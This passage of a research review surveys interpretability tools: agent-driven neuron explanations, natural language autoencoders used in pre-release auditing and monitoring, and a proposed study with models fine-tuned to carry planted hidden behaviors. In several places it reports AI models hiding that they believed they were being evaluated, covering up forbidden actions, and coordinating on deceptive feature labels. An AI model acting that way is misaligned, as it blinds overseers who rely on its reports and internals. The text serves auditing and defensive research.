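Visualization researchers know that such evidence is weak, and Khayat and colleagues' count showed that they seldom measure people's performance. Performance is especially hard to measure for features because, as Kim and colleagues point out, no one has a list of correct explanations to compare with, and the automatic measures can disagree about the same explanation.

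This is a good reason not to score people on whether they chose the "right" explanation for a feature. They can still be scored on their conclusions about the model's behavior, which anyone can check by running the model.

### Agents that run the experiments

Early automated explanations came from a language model that read a fixed set of examples. An agent can instead guess an explanation, write new text to test it and then revise it. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used agents this way to describe neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba.

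They then tested the descriptions by giving them to other models. A judge used a description to predict whether the neuron would fire on a passage, and was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text. In another test, a model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations. Switching the neuron off worsened the predictions of the model containing it, and substituting the simulated activations undid 73 percent of the repairable damage. Models could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

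The 95 percent is the least impressive of these results, because random text seldom contains near misses, such as the word "state" for the "sta" feature in DECODE. The written texts are better evidence, because a vague or wrong description would seldom lead to text that activates the feature more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of existing text.

Agents can also choose which units to examine. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to pick neurons based on their example passages, descriptions and lens readings. The chosen neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in fine-tuned models. They were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labeled examples. In ConceptViz, a person does much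 the same selection work, but with a map.

### Translating activations into text

A newer method needs no list of features or neurons. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model to work as a pair. The first receives a hidden state $h$ and writes a description of it. The second receives only the description and tries to rebuild the hidden state:

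$$h \;\rightarrow\; \text{text} \;\rightarrow\; \hat{h}$$

Training rewards the pair for making $\hat{h}$ close to $h$. The design resembles an SAE, with a passage of text in place of a short list of active features. To learn what a model represented at one token, a user can read the passage instead of opening dozens of feature pages.

Anthropic used this method to check Claude Opus 4.6 before release. It revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being evaluated but did not say so, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues supported these findings with independent methods. Agents with the tool also did better than those without it at investigating a model trained to misbehave.

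The training does not directly reward true or readable descriptions. If a false sentence does not affect the second model's reconstruction, the first model is not penalized for writing it. Fluent text may also be harder to doubt than a list of highlighted tokens. Descriptions became more informative during training, but each one still needs checking if much depends on it.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

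On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to explain networks completely. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team now focuses on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing models at other levels of detail. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

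Lindsey gives practical reasons. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their written reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to catch misbehavior. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to such incidents. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce, but translating activations into text works well enough that Anthropic uses it in production monitoring. However, Lindsey does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defense.

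This weakens the case for browsing as a way to catalog everything in a model. It matters less for tools that start from one prompt or one incident, because an investigator still has to find out what the model represented when it acted. But that investigator may now start with a text description and look at features only to check it.

### Why keep people involved?

When one language model explains a feature and another grades the explanation, both may make the same mistake. Kim and colleagues note that agents that run experiments carry the same risk, since a model still makes the final judgment. They also cite evidence that language models can coordinate to write deceptive feature labels. These problems matter most when the goal is to find out whether a model is trustworthy.

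People also notice mistakes that affect a whole collection. For example, someone who saw that many explanations in Concept Explorer mentioned double angle brackets might suspect that the prompt was the cause. An agent could look for such patterns too, but someone would have to think to ask.

In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez (2026) proposes a system in which experts in a field such as medicine could ask about a model's behavior, get an explanation in terms they know, and order a correction. They would not need to understand the model's internals, so they would probably never open a feature page.

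People don't need to search through millions of features themselves to do any of this. It would make more sense for agents to do most of the searching and for people to choose the questions, inspect random samples of the results and repeat the most important experiments. An interface for that work would look more like DECODE than a map, with each claim placed beside the evidence for it, including failed experiments.

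### A test with planted behaviors

To test whether an interface helps researchers discover true facts about a model, we need models we already know some facts about. One way to get them is to fine-tune eight copies of an open model so that each has a different hidden behavior, such as recommending a particular brand whenever the conversation turns to cooking. Two more copies would get ordinary fine-tuning with no hidden behavior, to measure how often researchers find things that aren't there.

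Each participant would spend an hour investigating each of the ten models. They would use the interface under test for five models and a plain search box with a ranked list for the other five. Each set of five would include one of the two models without a hidden behavior. Both versions would have the same features, example texts, steering controls and chat window, so that only the interface differed. The organizers would assign the models to the two versions at random and vary the order.

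At the end of each hour, the participant would write down one specific prediction, such as "it names this brand in most answers about pasta", or report finding nothing. Someone who did not know which version the participant had used would then test the prediction on new prompts. The main results would be the share of hidden behaviors found and the number of false claims, with opinions recorded separately.

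Suppose people find 40 percent of the behaviors with the list and 60 percent with the new interface. For an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent threshold, each version needs about

$$\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.4 \cdot 0.6 + 0.6 \cdot 0.4)}{(0.6 - 0.4)^2} \approx 94$$

investigations of models with a hidden behavior. Twenty-four participants would provide 96 for each version, in 240 hours of work. This is only a rough guide, because several investigations by the same person are not fully independent. It is twice as many people as the ConceptViz study had, and far more of their time.

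Three more groups would make the results more informative. The first would have only the chat window, because many hidden behaviors may be easy to find by asking the right questions. The second would use the new interface with the explanations shuffled among the features. If this group did as well as the one with unshuffled explanations, the explanations were not helping. In the third, an agent would work alone with the same data, to show whether people add anything to what the agent can find.

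Planted behaviors may be easier to find than natural ones, since fine-tuning could leave unusually clear traces. The organizers should therefore add some facts about ordinary models that researchers have already confirmed by intervention, such as the Texas step in the Dallas prompt. They would also have to check that the SAE represents the planted behaviors, since otherwise a failure could be due to the features rather than the interface.

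Much of this is already possible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested agents on a deliberately misaligned model, and Shone and Dunlap used fine-tuned models with hidden behaviors in their audits. The main thing missing is researchers willing to spend ten hours each studying the same models with different tools.
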